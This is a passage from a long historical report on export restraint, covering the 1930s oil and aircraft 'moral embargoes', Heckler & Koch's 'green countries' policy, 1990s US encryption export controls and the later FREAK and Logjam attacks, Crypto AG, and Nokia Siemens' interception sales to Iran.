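| 11,415 tonnes, the most in any month before the war | None | Down 28 per cent |
| 11,415 tonnes | Doubles the price of oil relative to wages | Held, with a slight dip in May |
| About 2,000 tonnes, the average for 1930 to 1935 | None | Down 80 per cent |

Washington could have defended either quantity as normal. The lower one would have crippled Italian industry, while the higher one would have let Italy avoid nearly all the damage by raising prices and holding down wages. Because the request for normal sales gave no figure, sellers could choose between the two.

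The model predicts that Italy would have needed 8,400 tonnes in April, 31,656 in May and none in June, so only the averages deserve much trust. It also covers only crude oil, although Italy had little refining capacity and bought most of its oil as finished fuel. The argument about army stocks does not rely on the model and is the stronger part of the case.

Italy's oil suppliers apparently meant to keep selling. Felice Guarneri, the Italian trade minister, recalled in his memoirs that all the large oil companies in Italy had formally promised to keep delivering on normal terms, even under a League embargo. Rising prices also gave them more reason to sell. An official index of oil prices in Italy rose about 41 per cent between June and November 1935, from 85.1 to 120.3, partly because buyers expected an embargo.

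The economist Charles Kindleberger later wrote that large American companies obeyed a State Department request to stop sending oil, while small ones hired tankers and made good profits in their place. Ristuccia points out that the League never imposed the oil embargo his account depends on, and that Kindleberger gave no source for what the companies did. The story plausibly explains how such a request could fail, but it is not evidence that this one failed that way.

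### The 1938 letter to aircraft makers

Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China since July 1937, and some of the aircraft it was using to bomb Chinese cities were American. Japanese buying rose steadily in the spring of 1938, Secretary of State Hull wrote in his June telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. The US government had licensed the export of 14 military planes on 9 June, and Japanese buyers had asked one American company about an exceptionally large number of bombers. In April alone Japan had bought nearly $2 million worth of American planes and engines, according to the Northern Advocate's *Suggested American Embargo* (1938). On 11 June Hull told the press that the government would discourage such sales.

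Some companies were unsure what he meant, so on 1 July Joseph Green, who ran the State Department's Office of Arms and Munitions Control, wrote to 148 people and companies in the trade. He said in the letter (*The Chief of the Office of Arms and Munitions Control (Green)*, 1938) that the Department "would with great regret issue any licenses" for aircraft, engines, parts, aircraft armament or bombs to countries whose forces were attacking civilians from the air. He did not name Japan. The wording implied that a company that insisted would get its licence. Green also suggested that any firm that could not get out of an existing contract tell the Department the contract's terms before shipping.

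Japan bought $9 million worth of American aircraft in the first half of 1938. By January 1939, all but one of the makers had agreed to stop selling aircraft to Japan, according to the Otago Daily Times' *American Munitions* (1939). Its headline called the sales forbidden, though no law banned them. The Spectator (1939) noted that some manufacturers could face legal action for breaking their contracts with Japanese buyers.

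In January the State Department publicly named the United Aircraft Corporation, the firm that held out, as the "one outstanding exception". About a week later, on 19 January, the company announced that it would "henceforth fully comply" with government policy, the Poverty Bay Herald's *Neutrality Pledge* (1939) reported. Publicity was the only pressure the government openly used. But United Aircraft needed the Department's licences for all its foreign sales of military aircraft, and the US Army and Navy were important customers, so it stood to lose business as well as its reputation.

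Some American equipment still reached Japan. Time reported aeronautical exports to Japan of $1,665,389 in the first five months of 1939. That is about $330,000 a month, down more than three-quarters from $1.5 million a month in the first half of 1938. The fall may have been larger, because the 1938 figure seems to count only aeroplanes, while the 1939 figure covers all aeronautical goods.

Old contracts explain much of what remained. In early 1939 Tswen-ling Tsui, a Chinese diplomat, asked Green about a press report that Japan was employing a corps of American aircraft engineers. Green recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* that he told Tsui the report was probably exaggerated. American firms had recently shipped some planes under contracts signed before June 1938, and they usually sent mechanics to assemble them. Tsui suspected that engineers were also supervising the manufacture of American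 designs in Japan under licence. Green said this was possible, but he did not know the terms of the companies' contracts. His letter had dealt with exports, and a company that had already sold the right to build its aircraft could withhold parts and advice, but Japan would still have the drawings.

### Why aircraft makers complied and oil exporters did not

The aircraft industry was small and its exporters had to register with the State Department, so Green could reach all of them with a single letter. Oil exporters did not have to register or obtain a licence, and in 1935 Roosevelt and Hull had addressed them through public statements.

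Licensing also let officials watch each sale. Another 1930s report in Time listed six months of military plane exports by country, down to $9,600 for Brazil. Officials sometimes heard about deals before anyone had signed. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of Controls (Green)* describes a telephone call from the Assistant Secretary of War, who had just learned that Soviet agents were approaching Boeing for four-engine bombers and Curtiss-Wright for fighters, along with the rights to manufacture both. In 1935, by contrast, the Commerce Department was piecing together what exporters had already shipped.

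Because the government could see who was selling, a company that gave up its Japanese orders could be fairly confident that its American rivals were doing the same. An oil company in 1935 had no such assurance and could reasonably expect someone else to supply any cargo it refused. Toshiba Machine reasoned the same way decades later, when it saw a French firm apparently take the Soviet order it had refused.

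Complying also cost aircraft makers less. They had other customers, above all Britain, and American aeronautical exports to countries other than Japan came to $38.2 million in the first five months of 1939. The request was easier to follow, too, because it specified which goods it covered and what conduct ruled out a buyer.

American officials had assured the League in 1935 that moral pressure would hold back oil exports, and The Spectator thought the aircraft case made the League's doubts look mistaken. It credited the success of 1938 to agreement between the public, the State Department and the White House. That agreement probably helped, but the comparison ignores the difference between the industries. American companies went on selling Japan other war materials while the aircraft makers held back. A British MP put American exports of war material to Japan at more than $325 million for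 1937 and 1938 (Hansard, 1939). The minister could not confirm the figure, because trade statistics did not separate materials for armaments from those for other uses. Even if the true total was a third of that, aircraft made up a small part of the trade, and public anger at Japan did not stop the rest.

### Japan's protest and the Export Control Act

Washington asked companies to stop, rather than ordering them to, for two reasons. Officials, including the heads of the Army and Navy, believed that an embargo on strategic goods might lead Japan to retaliate when the United States was not ready to fight, according to the State Department's history, *Relations With Japan 1938-1940*. The State Department also believed that a 1911 commercial treaty prevented it from restricting exports to Japan alone, because the treaty's most-favoured-nation clause promised to treat trade with Japan no worse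 than trade with other countries. A private company's voluntary refusal was not an act of government, so Washington could argue that the treaty did not apply.

In December 1939, soon after the Soviet Union attacked Finland, Washington extended its moral embargo to include materials and know-how. In his *Statement Discouraging the Sale of Airplanes to Belligerents Who Bomb Civilians* (1939), Roosevelt asked exporters to take the policy into account when selling materials essential for making aircraft. According to the Press Association's *Moral Embargo*, the State Department later that month added plans, plants, manufacturing rights and technical information for producing aviation petrol, which affected both Russia and Japan.

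On 6 January 1940, Japan's ambassador, Kensuke Horinouchi, protested that Japanese firms now found it virtually impossible to import American planes or parts, and that several deals under negotiation had collapsed. He argued that the effect was much like that of an export embargo and broke the 1911 treaty. He also denied that Japan bombed civilians as such. His complaint is evidence from the buyer's side that the sellers' compliance had denied Japan American aircraft, and it suggests that most of the old contracts had run out by then.

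Hull's reply, in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Japanese Ambassador (Horinouchi)*, listed dozens of Japanese air raids on Chinese cities and about 200 reported cases of bomb damage to American property in China. He wrote that the policy was aimed at a practice, not at any country, and that the government had only invited exporters "voluntarily to cooperate", which did not infringe the treaty.

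One case in the exchange shows that a company's restraint could be barely voluntary. The Universal Oil Products Company had a provisional agreement with the Japan Gasoline Company on processes for making iso-octane, a high-grade aviation fuel. The American company had told the State Department about the negotiations, and the Department had made no objection. The Department then sent the company a letter, and the company withheld its side of the deal. Horinouchi said that the letter had left the company no alternative. Hull answered that the Department had given its approval before continued bombing led it to extend the policy. He added that the United States also needed to conserve certain commodities and technical processes for its own defence, a reason unrelated to Chinese civilians.

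National defence became the basis for legal controls. The United States had given notice in July 1939 that it would end the 1911 treaty, which lapsed six months later. On 2 July 1940 the Export Control Act gave the President power to prohibit or limit exports of basic war materials in the interest of national defence. From August the government refused licences to send Japan aviation petrol and most types of machine tool, and in September it announced a ban on exports of iron and steel scrap. A request to withhold these goods had little chance of working, because many sellers could have filled the orders. When Horinouchi complained that the scrap ban might look like an "unfriendly act", Hull told him the objection was "amazing", given Japan's conduct in China.

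The aircraft embargo therefore succeeded in securing compliance, and it denied Japan new American planes once the old contracts ran out, but Japan still had air power. Neither the requests nor the first legal refusals visibly changed Japan's conduct. The raids on Chongqing that began in May 1939 were still going on in early 1940, and *Relations With Japan 1938-1940* records Japanese troops moving into French Indochina in September 1940, after the legal controls had started. That month the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, warned that a drastic oil embargo might provoke a sudden attack by the Japanese army or navy.

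### Heckler & Koch's "green" countries

Heckler & Koch, a German maker of pistols, sub-machine guns and assault rifles, illegally sold G36 assault rifles to Mexico between 2006 and 2009, according to *Heckler & Koch becomes world's most ethical gunmaker* (2017), by the German public broadcaster DW. DW's *Heckler & Koch promises to sell guns ethically* (2016) reported that Mexico received several thousand of the rifles over a somewhat longer period, and that some ended up in the drug wars in the north of the country. In September 2015 German public television showed a documentary and a feature film about the sales in prime time.

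In November 2016 an unnamed manager told the news agency DPA that the company meant to sell only to "green" countries, meaning those that were democratic, not corrupt, and in NATO or close to it. Saudi Arabia, Mexico, India and Turkey were "yellow", and the company would stop seeking their business. The Independent also named Brazil, and reported that the company was excluding these countries because export permits for them had become hard to get. The manager also mentioned bad publicity, and said colleagues were still arguing about the policy.

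Wolf-Christian Paes, of the Bonn International Center for Conversion, welcomed the change but thought the company was following government policy. Jürgen Grässlin, a campaigner behind several lawsuits against the company, objected that nobody could hold a company to an anonymous promise. He and six other activists, who had each bought one share, attended the annual meeting in August 2017 and asked the company's leaders 110 questions. The company confirmed the new strategy at the meeting and said it dated from spring 2016.

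Heckler & Koch put the rule in writing in its *Consolidated financial statements as of December 31, 2017, and Group management report*. The company chose its green countries using three published measures: Transparency International's corruption index, membership of NATO or equivalent status (Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland), and the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. As with the aircraft makers, the restriction began with new business. The company would not seek new tenders in other countries, but it would complete existing orders if Germany licensed them. Transparency International Defence and Security welcomed the pledge in *Arms industry should follow positive steps made by Heckler & Koch* (2017) and asked for the exact criteria and a list of the countries.

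By its own count, Heckler & Koch has kept almost perfectly to its rule of selling only to green countries. Its *Management Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2024 attributes 99.97 per cent of the year's €343.4 million revenue to those countries. Sales elsewhere came to €109,000, and there were none in 2023.

The definition of green has changed. By 2020 Heckler & Koch said the rule allowed sales to members of NATO and the EU and to the four NATO-equivalent countries, with case-by-case approval for others that the German government treats as partners, such as South Korea and Singapore. The 2024 accounts name South Korea and Ukraine as examples of these partners. Neither version mentions corruption or democracy. Turkey failed the test in 2017 despite its NATO membership, but would pass under the newer wording. The accounts also combine most of the smaller green markets into a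 single line, worth €105.8 million in 2024, so outsiders cannot tell which countries it includes.

The rule also hasn't had a hard commercial test. Revenue rose from €182.0 million in 2017 to €343.4 million in 2024, as European governments bought more weapons after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A company with growing orders from permitted countries loses little by not selling to excluded ones, especially when German officials might refuse the export licence anyway. The policy still goes further than the law. In an entry in the lobbying register of Germany's parliament, the Bundestag (2025), the company calls it a voluntary self-restriction on top of the state's rules, and notes that the collapse of the governing coalition had left a planned arms-export law in doubt.

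Some of the excluded governments did not need another supplier, because Heckler & Koch had for decades sold licences to manufacture its guns. As many as 15 countries acquired one. Factories in Saudi Arabia, Mexico and Turkey, all on the 2016 "yellow" list, held licences for the company's older G3 rifle, as did factories in Pakistan and Iran. Ending direct sales did not cancel those licences, much as Green's 1938 letter did not recover the designs Japan already had.

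Buyers that Heckler & Koch excluded could turn to its competitors. SGB Media reported that Colt CZ had sales of about $30 million in Latin America in 2025, 15.6 per cent more than the year before. Heckler & Koch had stopped looking for orders in the region, but the total does not show whether any of Colt CZ's buyers were former Heckler & Koch customers. Neither Heckler & Koch's accounts nor the press coverage of its policy identifies an excluded government that went short of rifles or changed its conduct to get back on the list.

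## Why did export limits on encryption fail?

Aircraft makers gave up orders in 1938 because the State Department asked them to, but American software companies in the 1990s wanted to sell strong encryption abroad, and the law allowed them to sell only a weaker kind. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The export limits slowed its spread for some years, mainly among ordinary businesses. They collapsed once online trade needed encryption everywhere, programs could cross a border in seconds, and foreign firms had begun winning customers American firms could not serve.

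### Why the law treated encryption as a weapon

For decades after the Second World War, governments and armed forces bought nearly all encryption equipment, so the United States put all of it on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of military goods. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes how officials later tried to separate military from civilian encryption by strength. This failed because a system good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

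Being on the Munitions List made a product much harder to sell abroad. The Commerce Department, which handled dual-use goods, had 120 days to decide on an export and had to consider whether foreign firms sold an equivalent, and its decisions could be challenged in court. The State Department, which handled munitions, had no deadline, did not have to consider foreign equivalents, and was not subject to court review. It also asked for the name of the final customer, which companies selling through resellers often did not know.

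Congress asked the National Research Council to study the policy, and thirteen of the sixteen panel members received security clearances. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government inspect and influence commercial products, since every exporter had to submit its products for approval. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose some of their ability to eavesdrop in the long run.

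### What a company could export

The government loosened the rules in steps from 1983. The step that shaped the 1990s was a 1992 deal with the software industry, which gave mass-market programs easy export approval through the Commerce Department. Programs qualified if they used RC2 or RC4, the two approved methods, with keys no longer than 40 bits, and if users could not alter the encryption. To prove that a program worked as described, the company encrypted test data with a key from the State Department and sent back the result.

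A second limit allowed programs to use a public key of at most 512 bits to protect the step in which two computers agree on a secret key. The 40-bit and 512-bit limits are not directly comparable, because an attacker tries 40-bit keys one by one but breaks a 512-bit public key of the common RSA type by finding the two large primes that multiply to give it.

Products built only for banking could use encryption of any strength, and officials usually approved products stronger than the general limit for American-controlled companies abroad. But these informal exceptions were unreliable. One American company was still waiting after more than a year for a licence to use its own software with its foreign offices, although officials had called the approval a formality. A US bank wanted encryption for its branch in China, but the State Department held up the export over China's human rights record,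 and a Swiss firm got the contract.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, reviewed the products. Officials told the panel that they approved nearly all applications, and within weeks. Companies replied that they did not apply if preliminary talks went badly, and that the reported approval times did not include time spent redesigning products to satisfy the NSA. CoCom's low rejection rates had hidden refusals in the same way.

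### How long it takes to try every key

A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* ones and zeros, so there are 2^*n* possible keys, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. An attacker trying them one by one finds the right key, on average, about halfway through. The government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977 used a 56-bit key, which is 2^16, or 65,536, times harder to find than a 40-bit key.

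In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, answered a public challenge to break a 40-bit session with Netscape's online shop. Using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, he found the key in eight days after trying slightly more than half the possible keys. In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days on one $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second.

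In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. The machine tested around 90 billion keys a second. The table shows how long it would take to try every key at each of those two speeds.

| Key length | Possible keys | At 830,000 keys a second | At 90 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
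| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.3 × 10^25 years | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

A billion machines like the one built in 1998 would need about 120 billion years to try every 128-bit key. A 128-bit key costs a seller almost nothing more than a 40-bit one, so customers had little reason to accept the shorter key except that American law required it.

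The panel found no analytical basis for choosing 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. Even keys this short were a problem for the NSA. According to Diffie and Landau, interception equipment must select messages for recording within a fraction of a second. If a few per cent of the world's traffic had used weak encryption, an agency could have broken any given message but would have struggled to identify the ones worth breaking.

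### Companies as unwilling enforcers

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, kept two versions of it. The boxed version sold in the United States and Canada could use 128-bit keys. The downloadable version was limited to 40 bits because foreigners could download it. Downloading was easier than going to a shop, so the weak version became much more common among Americans too. Web servers had to support both strengths, and Netscape's designers made the browser and server negotiate the best method they shared.

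When companies did offer strong encryption software online, they had to judge where each downloader was, and the law did not explain how. In a 1994 letter to a lawyer, the State Department suggested that a site could admit only computers in the United States and Canada, or keep the program in a folder whose name changed every few minutes and post the current name beside a notice that the software was for Americans and Canadians only. In *Attack of the week* (Cryptography Engineering, 2015), the cryptographer Matthew Green calls the address checks on Netscape downloads "paltry" and easy to get around.

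From 1997 Netscape and Microsoft could export browsers with strong encryption if it stayed locked for most sites. The browser unlocked it when connecting to a site with a special certificate, which VeriSign issued to approved banks. A customer in Paris could therefore have 128-bit protection when checking a bank balance but 40-bit protection when sending a medical form. The seller enforced this restriction on end use through the product itself instead of relying on the buyer's promise.

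Microsoft used a similar lock for the encryption modules that plug into an operating system. Officials normally refused exports of software that accepted such modules, because a foreign firm could then supply a strong one. *Policy Options for the Future* (1996), a later chapter of the National Research Council's report, describes a design that checks each module for a digital signature and rejects any without one. The State Department accepted Microsoft's version of this design. Microsoft then shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American buyers could replace but often would not.

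Lotus sold Notes, a program that let office workers share documents and messages. In 1996 it gave the export version a 64-bit key, but encrypted 24 of those bits so that only the NSA could recover them. The NSA then had to search only 2^40 keys, about 17 million times fewer than the 2^64 anyone else had to search. Compared with a 40-bit key, this gave foreign customers better protection against everyone except the US government.

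Other companies moved encryption development abroad. RSA Security hired foreign developers to write its encryption libraries, because U.S. law restricted exports of strong encryption but not imports.

No law limited what encryption Americans could use at home, but most companies did not want to pay to maintain two products, and a separate domestic version would have shown foreign customers that theirs was worse. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes the Clinton administration as deliberately using export rules to influence the domestic market. The FBI told the panel that the controls "may well have slowed the speed, proliferation, and volume" of encryption sold in the United States, a result Congress had never voted for.

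### Clipper and key recovery

The government also offered to accept stronger encryption from companies if officials could obtain the keys. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, a replacement for DES with an 80-bit key, meant at first for secure telephones. The government split a copy of each chip's key into two parts, held by different federal agencies. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both parts and decrypt the calls.

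Clipper became a federal standard in February 1994 but found few buyers. That May, Stephen Walker, president of the security company Trusted Information Systems, told Congress that it would be "an expensive program that will yield few if any results" (Walker (1994)). Foreign buyers had reason to avoid a telephone to which the US government held a spare key, and the people American police most wanted to listen to could buy something else.

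Officials then applied the same idea to exports. In August 1995 they proposed easing the rules for software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved holder kept a copy of the keys. In late 1996 they renamed the arrangement "key recovery" and let companies export 56-bit products during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop key recovery in the meantime. Products that already had key recovery could be exported at any strength.

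Companies found spare keys useful when employees lost theirs, but objected to the government deciding who held them. The policy also hurt sales of products that had no back door. A working group of presidential export advisers reported in 1998 that foreign governments and local security firms were telling customers that the US government could read everything encrypted with American products. In September 1998, before the window closed, the administration let companies export 56-bit products after one technical review. According to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*, they no longer had to submit or renew key-recovery plans. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had already shown that a 56-bit key could be found in less than three days.

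Diffie and Landau think the public argument for access also divided its supporters. Officials could hardly defend spying on friendly governments in public, so they talked about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. That steered their proposals towards what police need, which is access to one suspect's messages under a court order. Intelligence agencies wanted to search large volumes of foreign traffic secretly, and they lost interest in a scheme that would not let them.

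### Foreign products and what they were worth

Trusted Information Systems began counting encryption products in 1993, and by March 1996 its list included 1,181 worldwide. Opponents of the controls often cited the list, but it was poor evidence that foreigners could buy good protection. The company had brochures for the foreign products but had obtained fewer than a tenth of them, and the National Research Council's panel found serious faults just by reading the manuals. One British product accepted a key one character long. The panel did not think, however, that American security products were better on average.

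The more important distinction was between separate encryption programs and encryption built into software that people already used. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA released in January 1996 found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption. Office workers seldom install an extra program to encrypt their files, so the controls owed much of their effect to American dominance in word processors, browsers and operating systems.

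By 1999 that advantage was weakening. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey from George Washington University, identified 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the 805 products used methods stronger than DES.

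The limits had created some of this business. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market for internet banking software, and encryption accounted for a tenth of its revenue or less. Baltimore Technologies, an Anglo-Irish firm, sold a program that sent traffic from a 40-bit browser through its own 128-bit software, so customers could keep using their free American browser.

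Americans for Computer Privacy, which opposed the controls, partly funded the study by Hoffman and colleagues, who found most of the new products through search engines and company web pages. Their count shows that many firms offered strong encryption, but gives little idea of how many people used it. Brokat's customers are better evidence, because they had wanted an American product and bought a German one. CoCom's members had argued over the foreign availability of machine tools and computers, but a foreign programmer needed far less capital to compete than a manufacturer of those goods did.

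### How much did the controls cost?

| Estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Known losses in 1993, from a survey cited by the Software Publishers Association | $160 million |
| Revenue at risk in 1993, according to the Business Software Alliance | $6 to 9 billion |
| Encryption sales at risk in 2000, according to the Computer Systems Policy Project | $3 to 6 billion |
| Sales of associated computer systems at risk in 2000, from the same group | $30 to 60 billion |

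All these figures came from industry groups that wanted the controls lifted, and they measure different things. Revenue "at risk" includes sales that a company may still make. The largest figure counts the value of whole computer systems, assuming that a customer who rejected weak encryption would also reject the computer.

The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It put the minimum at a few hundred million dollars a year and expected growth. Part of the difficulty was deciding what counted as a lost sale. If a foreign bank never invites an American company to bid, the reason might be export paperwork or price, and the company may never hear about the contract. If Notes loses a sale over its encryption, the loss could be counted as the value of that feature or of the whole program.

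Some losses also went unreported because companies feared that public criticism would count against their next licence application, so they spoke to the panel on condition of confidentiality. When the Commerce Department asked companies about the effects for its own study, it received far fewer answers than it had expected. The low estimates are therefore probably too low, though the high ones are not necessarily credible.

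### Source code as speech

Encryption software is also text, and the government had tried to control cryptographic ideas before it focused on products. In the 1970s an NSA employee, acting unofficially, warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The National Research Council reports that the university consulted its lawyers and the talk went ahead.

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program with keys far longer than the export limit. Someone else posted it to an internet discussion group, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for possible export violations from 1993 and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. MIT Press had meanwhile printed PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book in a typeface that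 a scanner could read easily, and the government did not challenge the book.

Philip Karn, an engineer, tested the same boundary by asking for a ruling on Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*. The State Department let him export the book, which contained printed source code, but not a disk containing the same code. Critics objected that terrorists could type in the printed code. The panel was more sympathetic to the officials, noting that typing adds a step at which an adversary may make mistakes, and that approving the disk would have made it hard to refuse other software. A federal judge in Washington dismissed Karn's lawsuit in March 1996.

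Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method and discuss it at open meetings. In February 1995 he sued the government, arguing that requiring a licence was censorship in advance and violated the First Amendment. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel refused to dismiss the case and held that source code was speech. She later ruled for Bernstein, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The rehearing never took place.

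Bernstein's case put pressure on the government but didn't produce a binding national ruling. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the government may require a licence to publish encryption code.

### From the State Department to the January 2000 rule

In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control. Software companies had wanted this for years, because Commerce had to consider whether similar products were available abroad. But Clinton's order exempted encryption from this requirement, and the State Department staff who had handled the applications moved to Commerce with them. The transfer recognised commercial encryption as a civilian product, but at first did little to make it easier to sell abroad.

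The administration next tried to get other countries to match its limits. In December 1998 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to exempt mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits from controls, which implied that they would control anything stronger. But each government still decided its own licences, and reports about Echelon, an interception network led by the United States and Britain, persuaded many Europeans that they needed protection from American eavesdropping. A report for the European Parliament described the network in 1999. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, later acknowledged that the United States spied on allied companies, though officials denied passing secrets to American firms.

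By 1999, a bill to loosen the controls had gone through five House committees. Diffie and Landau treat this as a main reason for the administration's retreat. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001) describes a more divided Congress, in which the armed services and intelligence committees had rewritten the bill to be much more restrictive. Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted support in Silicon Valley, announced the change of policy on 16 September 1999.

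The rule of 14 January 2000 made key length largely irrelevant. After a single review, a company could export a "retail" product, meaning one it sold widely and did not customise. It could ship if it heard nothing for thirty days. Sales to foreign governments and sales of equipment for large communications networks stayed under tighter control. Anyone could post free source code online after notifying the government. In June the European Union ended licensing among its members and close partners, and in July the United States did much the same for those countries.

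Open-source software had made export limits especially hard to enforce. Officials could refuse a licence to a company such as Netscape, but they had less control over volunteers in several countries who wrote a program together and put it on a website. Even if Americans left the encryption out, foreigners could add it themselves, since they had the source code. The limits also caused problems for the armed forces, which wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software. Its makers were leaving out strong encryption because they could not export it.

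### Did the controls buy time?

Supporters of the controls told the National Research Council that much of the world's intercepted traffic was still unencrypted in the mid-1990s, and that American companies dominated the software market so thoroughly that limits on their products affected users everywhere. The panel agreed that the controls had this effect. It said that two copies of PGP abroad posed no threat to the NSA, but twenty million might. On this view, foreign downloads and pirated disks mattered little as long as strong encryption remained inconvenient to use.

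Encryption was also rare inside the United States, where people could legally use any strength they liked, so lack of interest must explain part of the delay. But the controls had weakened American products too, so the comparison is imperfect. The panel thought that both lack of interest and the controls contributed to the delay. Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but concluded that the policy had worked for forty of its fifty years.

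American companies generally complied, but the controls did not keep strong encryption from the major powers, which designed their own, or from anyone determined enough to download PGP. They did delay its arrival in the software that foreign businesses and minor officials used every day, probably by several years. The NSA has not published what it learned in that time, so the intelligence benefit cannot be compared with the lost sales. Customers who changed their behaviour often did so by avoiding American suppliers.

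### Export-grade keys in 2015

The weak options remained in web software after the law stopped requiring them. Most engineers thought this harmless, because modern browsers did not ask for export-grade encryption. On 3 March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that Censys' *The FREAK Attack* credits to Karthikeyan Bhargavan at INRIA and the miTLS research team. The attacker must control part of the connection between browser and website, for example by running a public wireless network:

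1. The browser asks the website for normal encryption.
2. The attacker changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
3. The website sends a 512-bit key, signed with its genuine long-term key.
4. A bug in the browser makes it accept the short key, although it never asked for one.
5. The attacker factors the key, recovers the session's secret, and can then read or alter everything.

Factoring a 512-bit key took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing. Many servers made one export key when they started and reused it until they restarted, so factoring that key once could open every vulnerable connection during that time. Scans found export-grade support on up to 36.7 per cent of the 14 million sites whose certificates browsers trusted, according to Cryptography Engineering. They included the public websites of the White House, the FBI's tip line and the NSA. The researchers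 demonstrated the attack on the NSA's site, although an outside company hosted it and no secret NSA traffic was involved.

Logjam followed in May and exploited the other common way of agreeing on a key, Diffie-Hellman exchange. This time the fault was in the protocol that all browsers and websites shared. The website signs the numbers it sends but not the name of the method it has chosen, so an attacker can pass off export-grade numbers as normal ones. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that 8.4 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular still supported the export option. Over 92 per cent of those used one of two 512-bit primes. After a week of preparation for each prime, the team could break a connection in about a minute.

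Developers added the more common prime to Apache, a widely used web server program, in 2005, five years after the US government had stopped enforcing its limit on key length. A licensing office can withdraw a rule in a day, but thousands of separate organisations had to update their software to remove support for the short keys. Browser makers responded by refusing those keys.

### Crypto AG

The United States and West Germany also secretly controlled Crypto AG, a Swiss company that was one of the main suppliers of cipher machines to countries that did not make their own. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF, working from a secret CIA history, reported that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had bought the company in 1970 through a foundation in Liechtenstein. The agencies had its machines designed so that they could break the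 codes, and sold them to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American military governments.

A buyer that is refused can look for another supplier, as the European banks did when they went to Brokat. Crypto AG's customers stopped looking because they thought they had bought good equipment from a neutral country. By the four outcomes used here, the sellers cooperated almost completely and the buyers went without secure communications for decades, which no export limit on encryption achieved. But the Soviet Union and China, the two most important targets, never bought the machines.

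The method worked only while it was secret. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who apparently knew nothing of the company's real owners, and held him for nine months until the company paid about $1 million for his release. The BND sold its share in 1993, while the CIA stayed until 2018. The method also relied on Switzerland's reputation, which the Swiss government had an interest in protecting. When Swiss officials learned what the journalists had found, they suspended the export licence of the company that had bought Crypto AG's international business.

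## Have telecommunications and surveillance companies kept their products from abusive governments?

Crypto AG's secret owners kept some control over its machines for decades after delivery, which few sellers of communications equipment can do. The cases below are ordered from least to most control: equipment already delivered, an operator's exit from a country, promises that a state helped to enforce, and a satellite service.

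### Nokia Siemens Networks in Iran

Most countries require telephone networks to have a wiretapping function, known as lawful interception. An officer enters a phone number, and the network's switches copy every call to or from it and send the copies to the authorities. There, equipment called a monitoring centre records the calls and lets officers search and listen to them. It works the same way whether or not a court has approved the tap.

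Nokia Siemens Networks, a Finnish-German joint venture, supplied about a third of the capacity of two major Iranian mobile operators, MCI and Irancell. Executive Barry French told a European Parliament committee in 2010 that both operators had received interception capability and that MCI had also bought a monitoring centre, DW reported. The company said the system covered only local voice calls and that it had supplied nothing to filter the internet or inspect its traffic (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Provision of Lawful Intercept capability in Iran*).

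Nokia Siemens Networks sold its monitoring-centre business to Perusa, a German investment fund, at the end of March 2009. This was before Iranian police crushed protests over a disputed presidential election that June, so the sale was not a response to the crackdown. Later that year the company halted its remaining monitoring-centre work in Iran, citing credible reports of political repression, and said it would no longer supply such centres to any country, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clarification on Nokia Siemens Networks' business in Iran*. The European Parliament still condemned the company in February 2010 (Fildes, 2010, *MEPs condemn Nokia Siemens 'surveillance tech' in Iran*). Barry French, a company executive, later conceded that it should have understood the issues in Iran better in advance.

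Nokia Siemens Networks stopped selling monitoring centres, but MCI kept the one it had, and the same products stayed on the market under a new owner. Perusa bought the business, which was renamed Trovicor and continued to serve other governments. Bloomberg reported in 2011 that interrogators in Bahrain had confronted a detained activist with transcripts of his text messages, and that Trovicor had maintained the system the transcripts came from.

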